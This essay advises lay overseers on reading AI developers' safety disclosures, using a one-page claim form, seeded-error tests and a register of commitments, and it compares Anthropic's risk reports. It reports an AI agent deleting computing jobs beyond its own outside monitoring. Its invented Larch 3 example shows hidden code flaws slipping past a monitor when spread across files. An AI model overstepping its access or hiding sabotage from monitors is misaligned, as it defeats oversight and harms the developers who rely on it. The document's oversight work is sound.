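The usual advice is to write in layers, with one page for the overseers, a few pages of methods for their adviser, and then the full report and records. The developer also needs a rule about what must appear on the first page, because the system card had layers of a sort and the important qualification still stayed in the lower one. The first page should list any result that changed after it was first recorded, any missing result, and any test on which the model crossed a warning line, each with the page number of its evidence. Someone who did not draft the first page should then check that it claims no more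 than the later pages do.

The first page should also give a range for any result from a small sample. For example, none of the 15 people who answered Anthropic's question gave yes as their final answer. If they had been a random sample of a large workforce, up to about 18% of that workforce could still plausibly have answered yes, at 95% confidence. Anthropic's sample wasn't random, so the real uncertainty is harder to state. A range like this takes one line, and a director can understand it without knowing the formula.

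Fixed fields also encourage box-ticking. Samadi's framework scores a claim out of 100 in eight categories, and he warns that a developer could mention all eight without producing better evidence, so he gives credit for connections between them. For instance, a threshold has to lead to a decision, and a safeguard has to change the estimate of the remaining risk. McCaslin and colleagues tried to solve the same problem with narrower questions. They asked whether somebody independently reviewed a test's answers, rather than whether the report describes how the developer made the test, because almost any sentence would satisfy the second question.

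Narrow questions help, but no form can anticipate everything. Few designers would have thought to include a field for the title of a staff survey, so the page should end with a free-text field for the strongest evidence against the claim. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic could have entered the results of a test in which the model had to make code run faster. The model achieved a 427-fold speed-up with experimental software around it, but at most 190-fold with the standard software, so Anthropic suspected that its usual tools were limiting the model's performance. It estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to reach 300-fold. The first page should also give trustees Anthropic's statement that its case for ruling out the threshold was "more tenuous than for any previous model".

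A developer could fill the field with a weak objection and then rebut it. This is harder if someone who ran the test or disagreed with the conclusion writes and signs the entry. As a similar safeguard, STREAM requires developers to say explicitly if no notable disagreement arose. The overseer can also keep the entry and compare it with what an outside assessor finds later. If the assessor quickly finds a much stronger objection, that is some evidence that the developer was not candid.

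### A completed one-page claim

The example below is for an invented model, Larch 3, which its developer's staff use to write code. The risk is that the model hides a security flaw in the developer's software. To test their monitoring, engineers told the model to plant such flaws and counted how many the monitoring caught.

| Part | Entry for Larch 3, 6 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claim | Our monitoring catches at least 95% of Larch 3's attempts to hide a security flaw in our code. |
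| Threshold and date | At least 95% caught. We set this on 3 August 2026 and began testing on 14 September. |
| Result | The monitoring caught 58 of 60 attempts (97%). With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 88%. (Details: page 14) |
| Who ran the test, with what access | Six of our engineers spent ten working days on the version that staff now use. The monitoring team did not know which tasks were tests. No outsider took part. |
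| What we left out | We planned 64 attempts, but software faults stopped four and we have not repeated them. If the monitoring had missed all four, it would have caught 58 of 64 (91%). Our security team removed the names of some tools from the full report. The conclusion does not depend on them. |
| What changed since May | In May the monitoring caught 47 of 48 attempts by Larch 2 (98%). The new tasks are longer and harder to monitor, so the two results are not directly comparable. |
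| What would reverse the conclusion | Four or more misses in 60 attempts, or one confirmed miss in real use. We would then stop the model from editing security code until a new test succeeded. |
| Signed | R. Okafor, head of security, 5 November 2026, after reading the full results. One of the six testers disagreed with the conclusion and wrote the entry below. |
| Strongest evidence against the claim | Both misses involved a flaw that the model had spread across several files. It tried this only five times and succeeded twice. If it did so every time, I think our monitoring would fall far short of 95%. (L. Brandt, tester) |

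A director with no technical training could find several problems here. The plausible range extends below the threshold, and the four missing attempts could have changed the result. More seriously, one method worked two times out of five, which the overall figure of 97% does not show. The director could reasonably ask the company to repeat the four attempts, run another 30 using several files, and keep the model away from security code until then. An expert would still have to judge whether a model that plants a flaw on an engineer's instructions behaves like one that does so on its own.

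## Trying a disclosure out on its readers

The designer of a form like the one for Larch 3 knows its weak points, so they cannot easily judge what a director seeing it for the first time would miss. Asking the director whether the form was clear doesn't help much, because people can feel well informed and still accept something false. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants. People who saw an explanation with each of an AI system's recommendations were more likely to accept the recommendation, even when it was wrong. Those explanations covered single recommendations, not whole safety reports, but a tidy one-page summary could plausibly have the same effect. The designer therefore has to give the form to some readers and see what they notice.

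### Drug labels and mortgage forms

The drug facts box is a one-page table showing how people fared with and without a drug. Two American doctors developed it and tested it in a series of trials, which *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) summarises. In one trial, 231 people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, one of them clearly better. A randomly chosen group also got a facts box for each drug, while the rest got the standard small print about risks. With the boxes, 68% chose the better drug, compared with 31% without them. *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"* (Wiencke) adds that 70% of people with the boxes and 8% of those without them recognised that this drug was "a lot more effective". In another trial, 72% of people with a box and 9% of those without one could tell how much a heart drug reduced the risk of a heart attack. Of those without a box, 65%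 overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

These differences are so large partly because the standard advertisements gave no figures for how well the drugs worked, so people without a box had to guess. The trials are good evidence that lay readers can use figures when they get them, but weaker evidence that a table is better than a paragraph containing the same figures. A systematic review, *Effect of different visual presentations on the comprehension of prognostic information*, found three studies that compared tables with text directly. In two, the formats did about equally well (61% correct with a table and 64% with text in one, 60% and 61% in the other). In the third, readers got 85% correct with a table and 72% with text. An overseer should therefore insist on the missing figures before worrying about the layout.

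Schwartz and Woloshin were testing their own design, and they declared a financial interest as co-founders of a company, Informulary. But they did change the box in response to trial results. Early versions gave each result as both a percentage and a frequency, and they dropped the frequencies after a trial with 2,944 people found that percentages alone worked as well and sometimes better. A one-page safety claim should still include counts. In another trial of the same size, a brief explanation about the safety of new drugs raised the share of people who chose an older, equally effective drug from 34% to 53%. This suggests that a short warning on the first page can change decisions, though nearly half of readers still chose the new drug.

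After ten rounds of small-scale trials, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ran a larger test of its new mortgage forms. Kleimann Communication Group's *Know Before You Owe* (2013) reports the results for 858 people in 20 places. Each person received either the old forms or the new ones and had about an hour to answer 48 questions. On the 39 questions that measured accuracy, people got 59.3% right with the old forms and 76.2% with the new ones. The improvement was similar for experienced borrowers and newcomers.

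One task closely resembled an overseer's work. Participants compared the form a borrower gets when applying for a loan with the one they get just before signing, after some of the terms had changed. Accuracy rose from 54.9% to 69.0% with the better forms, so people still got nearly a third of these answers wrong. They also worked in a quiet, supervised room, unlike the hurried consumers that critics of mandated disclosure have in mind.

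The experiment also revealed a fault that the ten earlier rounds had not. People using the old forms did significantly better on a question about closing costs. The CFPB worked out why, changed the new form and tested it on consumers again before issuing its final rule.

### Studies of AI documentation

Very few studies have tested AI documentation on lay readers. The most useful is *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote a one-page card and a fuller report about each of two imaginary supermarket systems, one recognising shoppers' faces at the checkout and the other reading number plates in the car park. Each of 235 participants wrote an email supporting or opposing each system, using the card for one and the report for the other. Emails by the 105 participants who were members of the public scored an average of 2.92 out of 5 with the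 card and 1.91 with the report. These participants were also about a minute faster with the card, and 70% preferred it.

Two of the researchers scored the emails without knowing which document the writer had used. They gave high scores to emails that made a clear recommendation and backed it with varied arguments from the document. If the card had contained a false accuracy figure, an email that repeated it could still have scored five. One software developer found the card a little simple and wrote, "I can't help but think there may be something missing". The study did not test whether such suspicions were correct.

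Other research on AI documentation has mostly asked readers what they like or need. In a pilot for *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025), practitioners preferred a redesigned model card for quick comprehension 93.5% of the time. For *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues built an online display of AI test results with separate modes for researchers and policy readers, and interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff about which information mattered to them. Interviews can help a designer choose what to include, but readers can't report an omission they didn't notice.

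### A test with planted errors

Medical journals have a more direct method, which is to insert errors into a paper and count how many the reviewers find. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the BMJ. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training made little difference. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* found one trial of training's effect on error detection, in which trained reviewers found 3.25 errors out of nine and untrained ones found 2.7. If specialists miss about two thirds of the major errors, a short course is unlikely to make a trustee good at finding them. Improving the document may help more, but an overseer should test this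 too.

A seeded-error test of an AI disclosure could work as follows:

1. Take a real disclosure that the readers are unlikely to know. Cut it down to one claim and its evidence, change the names, and ask an expert to list any faults it already has. Then put the same material into the new format.
2. Plant the same errors in both versions. Readers must be able to find each one using the papers they receive, which should include the developer's safety framework and its list of planned tests.
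3. Recruit people who resemble the intended overseers, such as charity trustees, lawyers and accountants. Assign each of them to one format at random.
4. Give them as long as a real director would have, perhaps 45 minutes. Ask them to decide whether to approve the model, mark every statement they doubt and explain why. Don't tell them how many errors there are.
5. Count the errors that each reader found for the right reason, the false alarms and the minutes taken. The person scoring should not know who had which format.
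6. Tell the readers which statements were false and collect every copy, because a doctored safety report could do real damage if it got out.

Both versions need to contain the same facts. Otherwise, as with the drug facts box, the organiser won't know whether readers did better because of the format or because they had more information.

The table gives an example of each of four useful kinds of error.

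| Kind of error | Accurate text | Planted text | How a reader could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing denominator | "Our monitoring caught 27 of 45 attempts at sabotage." | "Our monitoring caught 27 attempts at sabotage." | Ask how many attempts there were |
| Moved threshold | "The model scored 24%, above our limit of 20%." | "The model scored 24%, below our limit of 25%." | Look up the limit in the safety framework |
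| Dropped test | Results for all five planned tests | Results for four tests, with no mention of the fifth | Count them against the list of planned tests |
| Conclusion stronger than the result | "In six hours, two testers got no help with weapons from the model." | "The model gives no help with weapons." | Compare the conclusion with the description of the test |

An organiser who needs more ideas for errors to plant can break the rules of a reporting standard one at a time. The teachers in *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* did this with medical reporting guidelines to put ten errors in each manuscript. The criteria in STREAM would work the same way for AI tests.

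The organiser has to count false alarms because a reader who marks every sentence will find every error. Suppose readers find an average of 1.6 of the four errors with the old format and 2.8 with the new one. If they raise about one false alarm each with either format, the new one is better. If false alarms rise from one to six, the new format may only have made readers more suspicious, and management will soon stop taking readers' questions seriously. If a reader spots a real fault that the expert missed, the organiser should not count it as a false alarm and should tell the developer about it.

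Testers should also keep the results for each kind of error separate. In *Student Ability to Identify Errors in Texts*, students on a one-semester writing course got better at finding surface errors and raised fewer false alarms, but did not improve at finding problems with a text as a whole. Similarly, a new format might help readers notice missing denominators but not overstated conclusions.

### How many readers the test needs

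Suppose that 40% of readers find the moved threshold with the old format, and the overseer wants to know whether the new format raises this to 70%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size (the test's power) and no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the two detection rates and *p̄* is their average, the number of readers needed for each format is:

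*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*))]² ÷ (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. With rates of 0.4 and 0.7, the formula gives (1.38 + 0.56)² ÷ 0.09, or about 42 readers per format and 84 in total. Smaller improvements require many more readers to detect. For rates of 0.4 and 0.6, the formula gives 97 per format.

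These figures are for one error. Planting four errors does not turn 42 readers into 168, because a careful reader tends to find several. Some people will also drop out. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 167 people registered and 131 completed the training and the review. At that rate, an overseer would need to recruit about 108 people to end up with 84. If each of the 84 charged $100 for an hour's work, the total would be $8,400. This is a lot for a small regulator, but a foundation could pay it once to test a format that many overseers would use.

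A body that can find only ten readers should have all ten use both the old and new formats on different disclosures, as Bogucka and colleagues did, while varying the order and which disclosure appears in which format. If nine of the ten find more errors with the new format, that is fairly good evidence, because chance would produce a result that lopsided only about 2% of the time. For eight of the ten, the figure is 11%. Splitting the readers into two groups of five would give weaker evidence. If four out of five found an error with the new format and one out of five with the old, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 20% of the time.

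Ten readers are also enough to reveal a serious failure. If none of them notices the dropped test, then at 95% confidence fewer than about 26% of similar readers would notice it, and the form needs to change. A misunderstanding that affects three readers in ten has a 97% chance of appearing at least once among the ten. The organiser can sit with each reader, ask them to think aloud and write down where they go wrong. After fixing the form, the organiser should try it on new people, because the earlier readers will be looking for the errors they saw.

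### Are planted errors too easy to find?

A planted error may be easier to find than a real one, because somebody had to think of it and the altered sentence may clash with the text around it, whereas a real error may have survived several rounds of editing. A little evidence supports this. Schroter's reviewers found roughly 30% of the major errors planted in the papers they reviewed, while *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. The two studies covered different papers and different kinds of fault, so the comparison is only suggestive.

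Using errors from past reviews makes the test more realistic. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report is a good source. The organiser could use Anthropic's original sentence about its survey of 16 staff, and include the system card's account of their first answers among the attached papers. Anthropic's staff wrote that sentence in earnest, and it passed the company's approval process. The organiser would have to change the names and figures in case a reader remembered the episode.

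Even these errors are probably easier to find than average, because a reviewer's list contains only errors that somebody found. The organiser also has to leave out errors that only private records could reveal, such as the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters. If readers find 70% of the errors in a test, they will probably catch a smaller share of the errors in a real disclosure.

The comparison between formats is more reliable than the detection rate, because both groups face the same errors. But the person who designed the new format should not choose those errors. A designer who knows that one error will be a missing denominator can add a field for denominators, and the detection rate will rise even if readers are no better at noticing other errors.

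## Spotting drift from one report to the next

To spot a moved threshold, overseers need the old limit as well as the new one. The organiser of a seeded-error test gives readers both, but a real overseer often has only the latest report. The old limit may be in a framework that the developer replaced a year ago, and few trustees would remember its wording. Overseers therefore need a commitments register, their own running list of what the developer has promised.

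### Building a commitments register

Each row of the register contains one promise in the developer's exact words, its date and source, the evidence that would show the developer had kept it, and its current status. A board secretary or programme officer could maintain the register, because copying and comparing sentences takes patience but no technical training.

The developer's safety framework is the best place to start looking for promises. Others are in public pledges, such as those leading developers made to the US government in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and in the future plans described in earlier reports. Anthropic (2026) publishes an overview of its voluntary commitments and says their core requirements overlap considerably. An overview like this helps an overseer find promises, but the overseer should copy the wording from the original documents, because even a careful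 developer can change a promise slightly when restating it.

In February 2026, Anthropic changed how it described a promise about safety reports. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5 a few months earlier, it had promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage by later models. The first edition of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 applied this promise to "all future models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". On 10 February, Anthropic changed "models" to "frontier models" and noted in the card's change log that this matched the original promise. The same day, it wrote on its policy page that the promise covered frontier models "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5.

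Each extra word could exempt some models. The difference had no effect at the time because Anthropic did publish a report on Opus 4.6. But a model only slightly better than Opus 4.5 might need a report under one wording and not under the other. An overseer who had copied the original sentence could compare the two wordings in a minute.

Overseers should also save a dated copy of every document. Anthropic has revised its February risk report, as METR anticipated in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), so a trustee who opens the report today may not see the sentences that the board received. When a promise changes, the overseer should mark the old row as replaced and add a new one below it, because deleting the old row would destroy the evidence of drift.

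The sample below draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the February risk report, and Anthropic's 31 August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

| Promise | Date and source | Evidence that would show it was kept | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | Policy 2.2, May 2025, restating a promise from September 2023 | A dated decision before each release that the safeguards were adequate | Replaced on 24 February 2026 |
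| Sabotage risk reports on frontier models that exceed Opus 4.5 | Launch of Opus 4.5, November 2025 | One report for each such model | Kept for Opus 4.6. Ask which later models count. |
| A risk report every three to six months | Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Publication dates | Kept in August. The next is due by mid-February 2027. |
| "We hope to develop new R&D assessment methods" | February risk report | A new test, with results for older models as well | Partly kept. A new test appeared in August. |
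| An outside review, roughly once a year, of whether Anthropic followed its own procedures | Policy 3.4, July 2026 | The reviewer's report | Unknown. Anthropic has not promised to publish it, so ask. |
| Monitoring of "most other forms" of internal use of AI agents | Post, 31 August 2026 | The share of each kind of traffic that Anthropic monitors | Anthropic says it has done this. Check the figures in the next risk report. |

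The fourth entry is a hope, and the register should record it as one. The evidence column is the hardest to fill in. If the overseer can't think of anything that would show whether a promise was kept, they should write "cannot be checked" and ask the developer to suggest evidence that would.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing important actions like pausing development.

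The grading helps with comparison because it gives a quotation and a reason for each of its 780 scores. An overseer can copy the quotations into a register and apply the same criteria to the developer's next framework. They can also see what other developers have promised. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so a developer would find it hard to argue that nobody could promise more. However, Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a commitment existed, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. Anthropic has also rewritten its policy since, so the 34% score doesn't describe the current version.

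A register may also matter legally. Under California law, a large developer can be liable for up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

### What drift looks like

Drift takes several forms, and each leaves a sign that a lay reader can see by laying two documents side by side.

| Form | Visible sign | What to ask the developer |
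|---|---|---|
| Reworded threshold | The same heading with a different definition | Would any current model have crossed the old threshold? |
| Dropped or replaced test | A test named in the last report but not in this one | How do the same models score on both tests? |
| Removed risk category | A missing chapter or row | Who deals with this risk now, and where do they report on it? |
| Late report | A model in use before its report appeared | What did you decide before the report was ready? |
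| Safeguard that depends on competitors | New conditions about what other developers do | Who decides whether the condition holds, and on what evidence? |
| Judgement in place of a measurement | "We believe" where there used to be a number | Whose judgement is it, and what would have changed it? |

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it removed persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change what people believe or do, as a risk category. OpenAI said it would handle this risk through its usage rules, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse. That may be reasonable, but removing a category can also improve a developer's ratings. Without persuasion, GPT-4o's overall rating would have been low instead of medium.

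The same revision allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The public acknowledgement is easy to check, so an overseer should enter it in the register as a new promise.

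Google's reporting became less timely. In 2023, Google and other developers promised the US government to publish a report on every significant new model they released. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the first model card for it on 16 April, 22 days later. Google said it waited because the first release was experimental, but the promise had no exception for experimental releases, and the public was already using the model.

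The largest change in Anthropic's policy concerns competitors. GovAI recounts that Anthropic committed in its first policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused while others with weaker protections carried on, the world could become less safe.

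Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. In one, it has a clear lead over its competitors and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the other, it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such an argument, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. It says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies, so an overseer will have trouble checking whether it has kept the promise. A layperson can still see that a firm promise became a conditional one, even if they can't easily judge Anthropic's argument about competitors.

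The timing of some smaller changes makes them worth recording. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit. In its next policy, that October, it extended the limit to six months because frequent testing was leaving staff too little time to improve the tests. It also replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from the threshold, saying that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. By February 2026, its argument about automated research relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff.

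On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its stronger security standard, which no longer required it to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that few employees could do this and that the dangers in question mostly didn't depend on theft. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. A director could reasonably have asked whether Anthropic would have failed the earlier version, though the timing doesn't prove that it would have.

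### Anthropic's February and August reports side by side

Both of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports rate the same four risks, so an overseer can begin by copying out the ratings.

| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings (called "sabotage" in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Anthropic corrected the February rating to low |
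| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that two ratings rose, for misalignment and known weapons, while automated research stayed at "low". But in the summary table of the February report, Anthropic rated automated research "very low", which would make its rating the third to rise. The discrepancy probably arose because Anthropic used both labels for this risk in February and revised the report in May. A director who noticed it could ask management for a list of every rating, with its date and any later corrections.

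The labels are a crude guide to how much the risk has changed. Mowshowitz doubted that any strict definition separated "very low" from "low" or "medium". According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote that its arguments on misalignment "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" and that it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. Anthropic also asked one of its models, with access to internal documents, to review this part of the report. The published review called the decision to raise the rating "genuinely contested inside the company". A board should ask for the arguments for and against such a decision.

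The first category's scope changed along with its name. In February, Anthropic included the possibility of models making "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". By Mowshowitz's account, the August version explicitly excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. This matters because one of the more worrying incidents in the August report may have been a mistake. An AI agent outside Anthropic's monitoring deleted a large number of computing jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The report describes the incident in a later chapter, so a reader who followed only the misalignment rating could have missed it.

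Comparing the two reports also shows that several tests had saturated, meaning they had become too easy to show whether one model was stronger than another. In February Anthropic already hoped to develop new ways of assessing research ability as the existing ones saturated. In August it wrote that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic therefore had less evidence that the risk was low, though the risk had not necessarily risen. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

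Anthropic introduced a harder test, CoBench, in which a model must diagnose technical problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. A layperson can see how far Model 2 is from that figure and ask why Mythos 5 scored lower than the older Mythos Preview, but it would take an expert to judge whether 85% is the right figure. Mowshowitz also wondered how Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 would score. Results for more models would make it easier to relate scores on the new test to scores on the old ones.

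The rating for novel weapons stayed the same, but in May 2026 Anthropic had narrowed the threshold behind it from any AI that could "significantly help" an attacker to only AI that can replace scarce experts. Anthropic's models might well have met the old threshold. According to The Next Web, the company wrote in August that they may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

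Timeliness is harder to compare, because a report published on time can still be out of date. On 8 July, Anthropic began allowing up to 30 days between the date a report describes and its publication, so that staff could be thorough without adding last-minute updates. The August report used all 30 days. Anthropic still considered some incidents from late July, but under the policy it does not promise complete information about anything after the date the report describes.

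### The gap in the bioweapon filters

Anthropic's most serious correction in August concerned the bioweapon filters that had not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months. In the February summary, it had listed "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" as one of its protections. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access to the unfiltered platforms. Many vendors had no screening that could stop even a less sophisticated attacker. Anyone can see that Anthropic's February and August accounts conflict, but only because Anthropic published the correction.

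Nobody could have found the gap by looking for drift, because it began when Anthropic first released models with the filters. There was no earlier, better practice to compare it with, and Anthropic's wording didn't change. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so conversations the filters would have flagged never reached a reviewer. Anthropic later wrote that in February it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

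A register could have helped, because its evidence column would have required a list of every platform and the share of conversations filtered on each. Whoever compiled the list might have left out the contractors, as the February report did, but a director could have asked whether the list included everyone with access.

In its own review, Anthropic used a model to search every message people sent during those months and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors hired to test the models' defences. Staff read the other 62 and 30 randomly chosen defence tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but it also wrote that the discovery raised the likelihood of "other, similar issues unknown to us". An overseer should therefore check what evidence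 supports older entries marked "kept".

In August, Anthropic published coverage figures for its monitoring of internal use. The blog ai.rud.is lists them, from full coverage of some traffic down to 0.02%, and points out that all the cybersecurity incidents behind the higher misalignment rating happened where Anthropic checked only 0.2% of traffic. On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had expanded this monitoring to most other internal use of AI agents. If it did, the 0.2% figure should be much higher in the next risk report. If the figure is missing, the overseer should ask for it.

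### Telling drift from justified revision

Developers have to change their tests and policies. They would learn nothing by repeating a saturated test for the sake of consistency, and if they could never relax a rule, they would probably write only weak ones. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. They argued that outsiders can't easily tell such weakening from legitimate revision without a change log that gives reasons.

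A good change log can be very short. Three days after Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company added a note that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system rather than the full system. The note lets readers see that the original claim was too broad. In the July 2026 log for its policy, Anthropic listed five changes and gave reasons for most of them. One change was to send fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, because some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely. The reason is plausible, but the change leaves fewer people able to notice a misleading redaction.

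The log has the least detail on the biggest change, the February 2026 rewrite, which gets two sentences and a link to a separate explanation. Anthropic's policy page offers marked-up copies of several minor revisions but not of the rewrite, though a marked-up copy of a completely new text would be almost unreadable. A table showing what happened to each old promise would be more useful, and an overseer who keeps a register already has half of it.

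Logs can also be incomplete or inconsistent. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that the company's list of changes to its framework in April 2025 did not mention that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (versions with extra training for a particular purpose). Anthropic wrote on its policy page that its April 2026 updates did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the policy's log it mentioned "some substantive changes" to the threshold for automated research. Most word processors can compare two documents automatically, so an overseer can check a log against the old and new texts in a few minutes.

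A developer that replaces a test should run the old and new versions on the same models. Suppose a model called Larch 2 scored 92% on an old test of hacking ability and its successor, Larch 3, scored 94%. On a harder test, they score 31% and 58%, a large improvement that was barely visible in the old scores. If the developer published only Larch 3's scores, a director would see a fall from 94% to 58% and might think the model had become less dangerous.

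The log should also name who approved each change and record any objections. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The public log doesn't record how anyone voted. Because directors approve changes to the policy, they have more power over it than they usually have over a risk report. The best time for them to object to a weaker promise is therefore before the vote.

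*Blueprints of Trust* proposes a more systematic record, a system card that developers would keep up to date, with a permanent identifier for each safety flaw they fix, much as software companies already number security flaws. If the gap in Anthropic's filters had such an identifier, an overseer could search for it in the corrected February report, the August report and every later system card. But the identifiers would not reveal a dropped test or a weakened promise, so the overseer would still need a register.

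Changes to a developer's rules are hardest to judge when one of its models is close to a threshold. Mowshowitz accepts that developers may relax a rule if they have good evidence, but thinks they should need much stronger reasons when a decision is pending. Overseers could ask the developer to report against both the old and the new threshold for at least one more report. In August, Anthropic would then have had to say separately whether its models could significantly help someone develop a novel weapon and whether they could replace the scarce experts. If Anthropic had said that its models could do the first but not the second, the trustees would know that the result depended on the new wording, and could ask an expert whether the change was justified.

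## Testing a disclosure for misrepresentation

A developer can keep the same thresholds and tests from one report to the next and still give readers the wrong impression of the results. To detect this, the overseer has to compare the disclosure with what the developer knew when writing it, because the problem won't be visible in old reports.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A doubling is the company's early-warning threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions that Anthropic's July policy sets for this threshold. First, the company must observe or expect its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must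 be plausible that the cause is AI doing research rather than, say, faster growth in computing power.

Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report. Its central estimate of the speed-up there was just below two, according to the commentator Markus Brinsa in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa reports that METR, which had access to the private version, used its figures to put the speed-up at 1.97 on one leading indicator, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

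In its review of 5 November, METR agreed that the risk was low. But it concluded that the report understated the acceleration and that the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

The public sentence accurately summarized the central estimate. But most readers would have concluded that Anthropic was confident of being below its threshold, and the private text doesn't support that. The public sentence is therefore a mild misrepresentation, whatever the reason for its wording.

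Anthropic has since moved closer to METR's view. Alongside its review, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a wider and heavily redacted study. In response to that study, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Then, on 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing it must make before selling shares to the public, and said there that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

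Anthropic can therefore argue that it was right in August about the speed it had observed. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks the company has already crossed the threshold. A lay reader can't settle that disagreement, but anyone who had read the policy could have noticed that the threshold covers what Anthropic *expects* as well as what it observes, while the August sentence covered only the present. So a director could have asked in August what the company expected by Christmas.

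### Asking for both versions

Overseers should ask for the public and private versions of every report, with each difference marked. A word processor can mark the differences in seconds. The marked copy should include sentences that the developer reworded as well as those it removed, because readers of the public version can see where text has been blacked out but not where it has been reworded.

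For each difference, the developer should state who asked for the change and why. The overseer can then consider whether the private passage would surprise someone who had read only the public one. The sentence about the factor of two fails this test. Confidentiality might justify withholding the measurements behind the estimate, but Anthropic could have written "close to two, and possibly above it" without revealing them.

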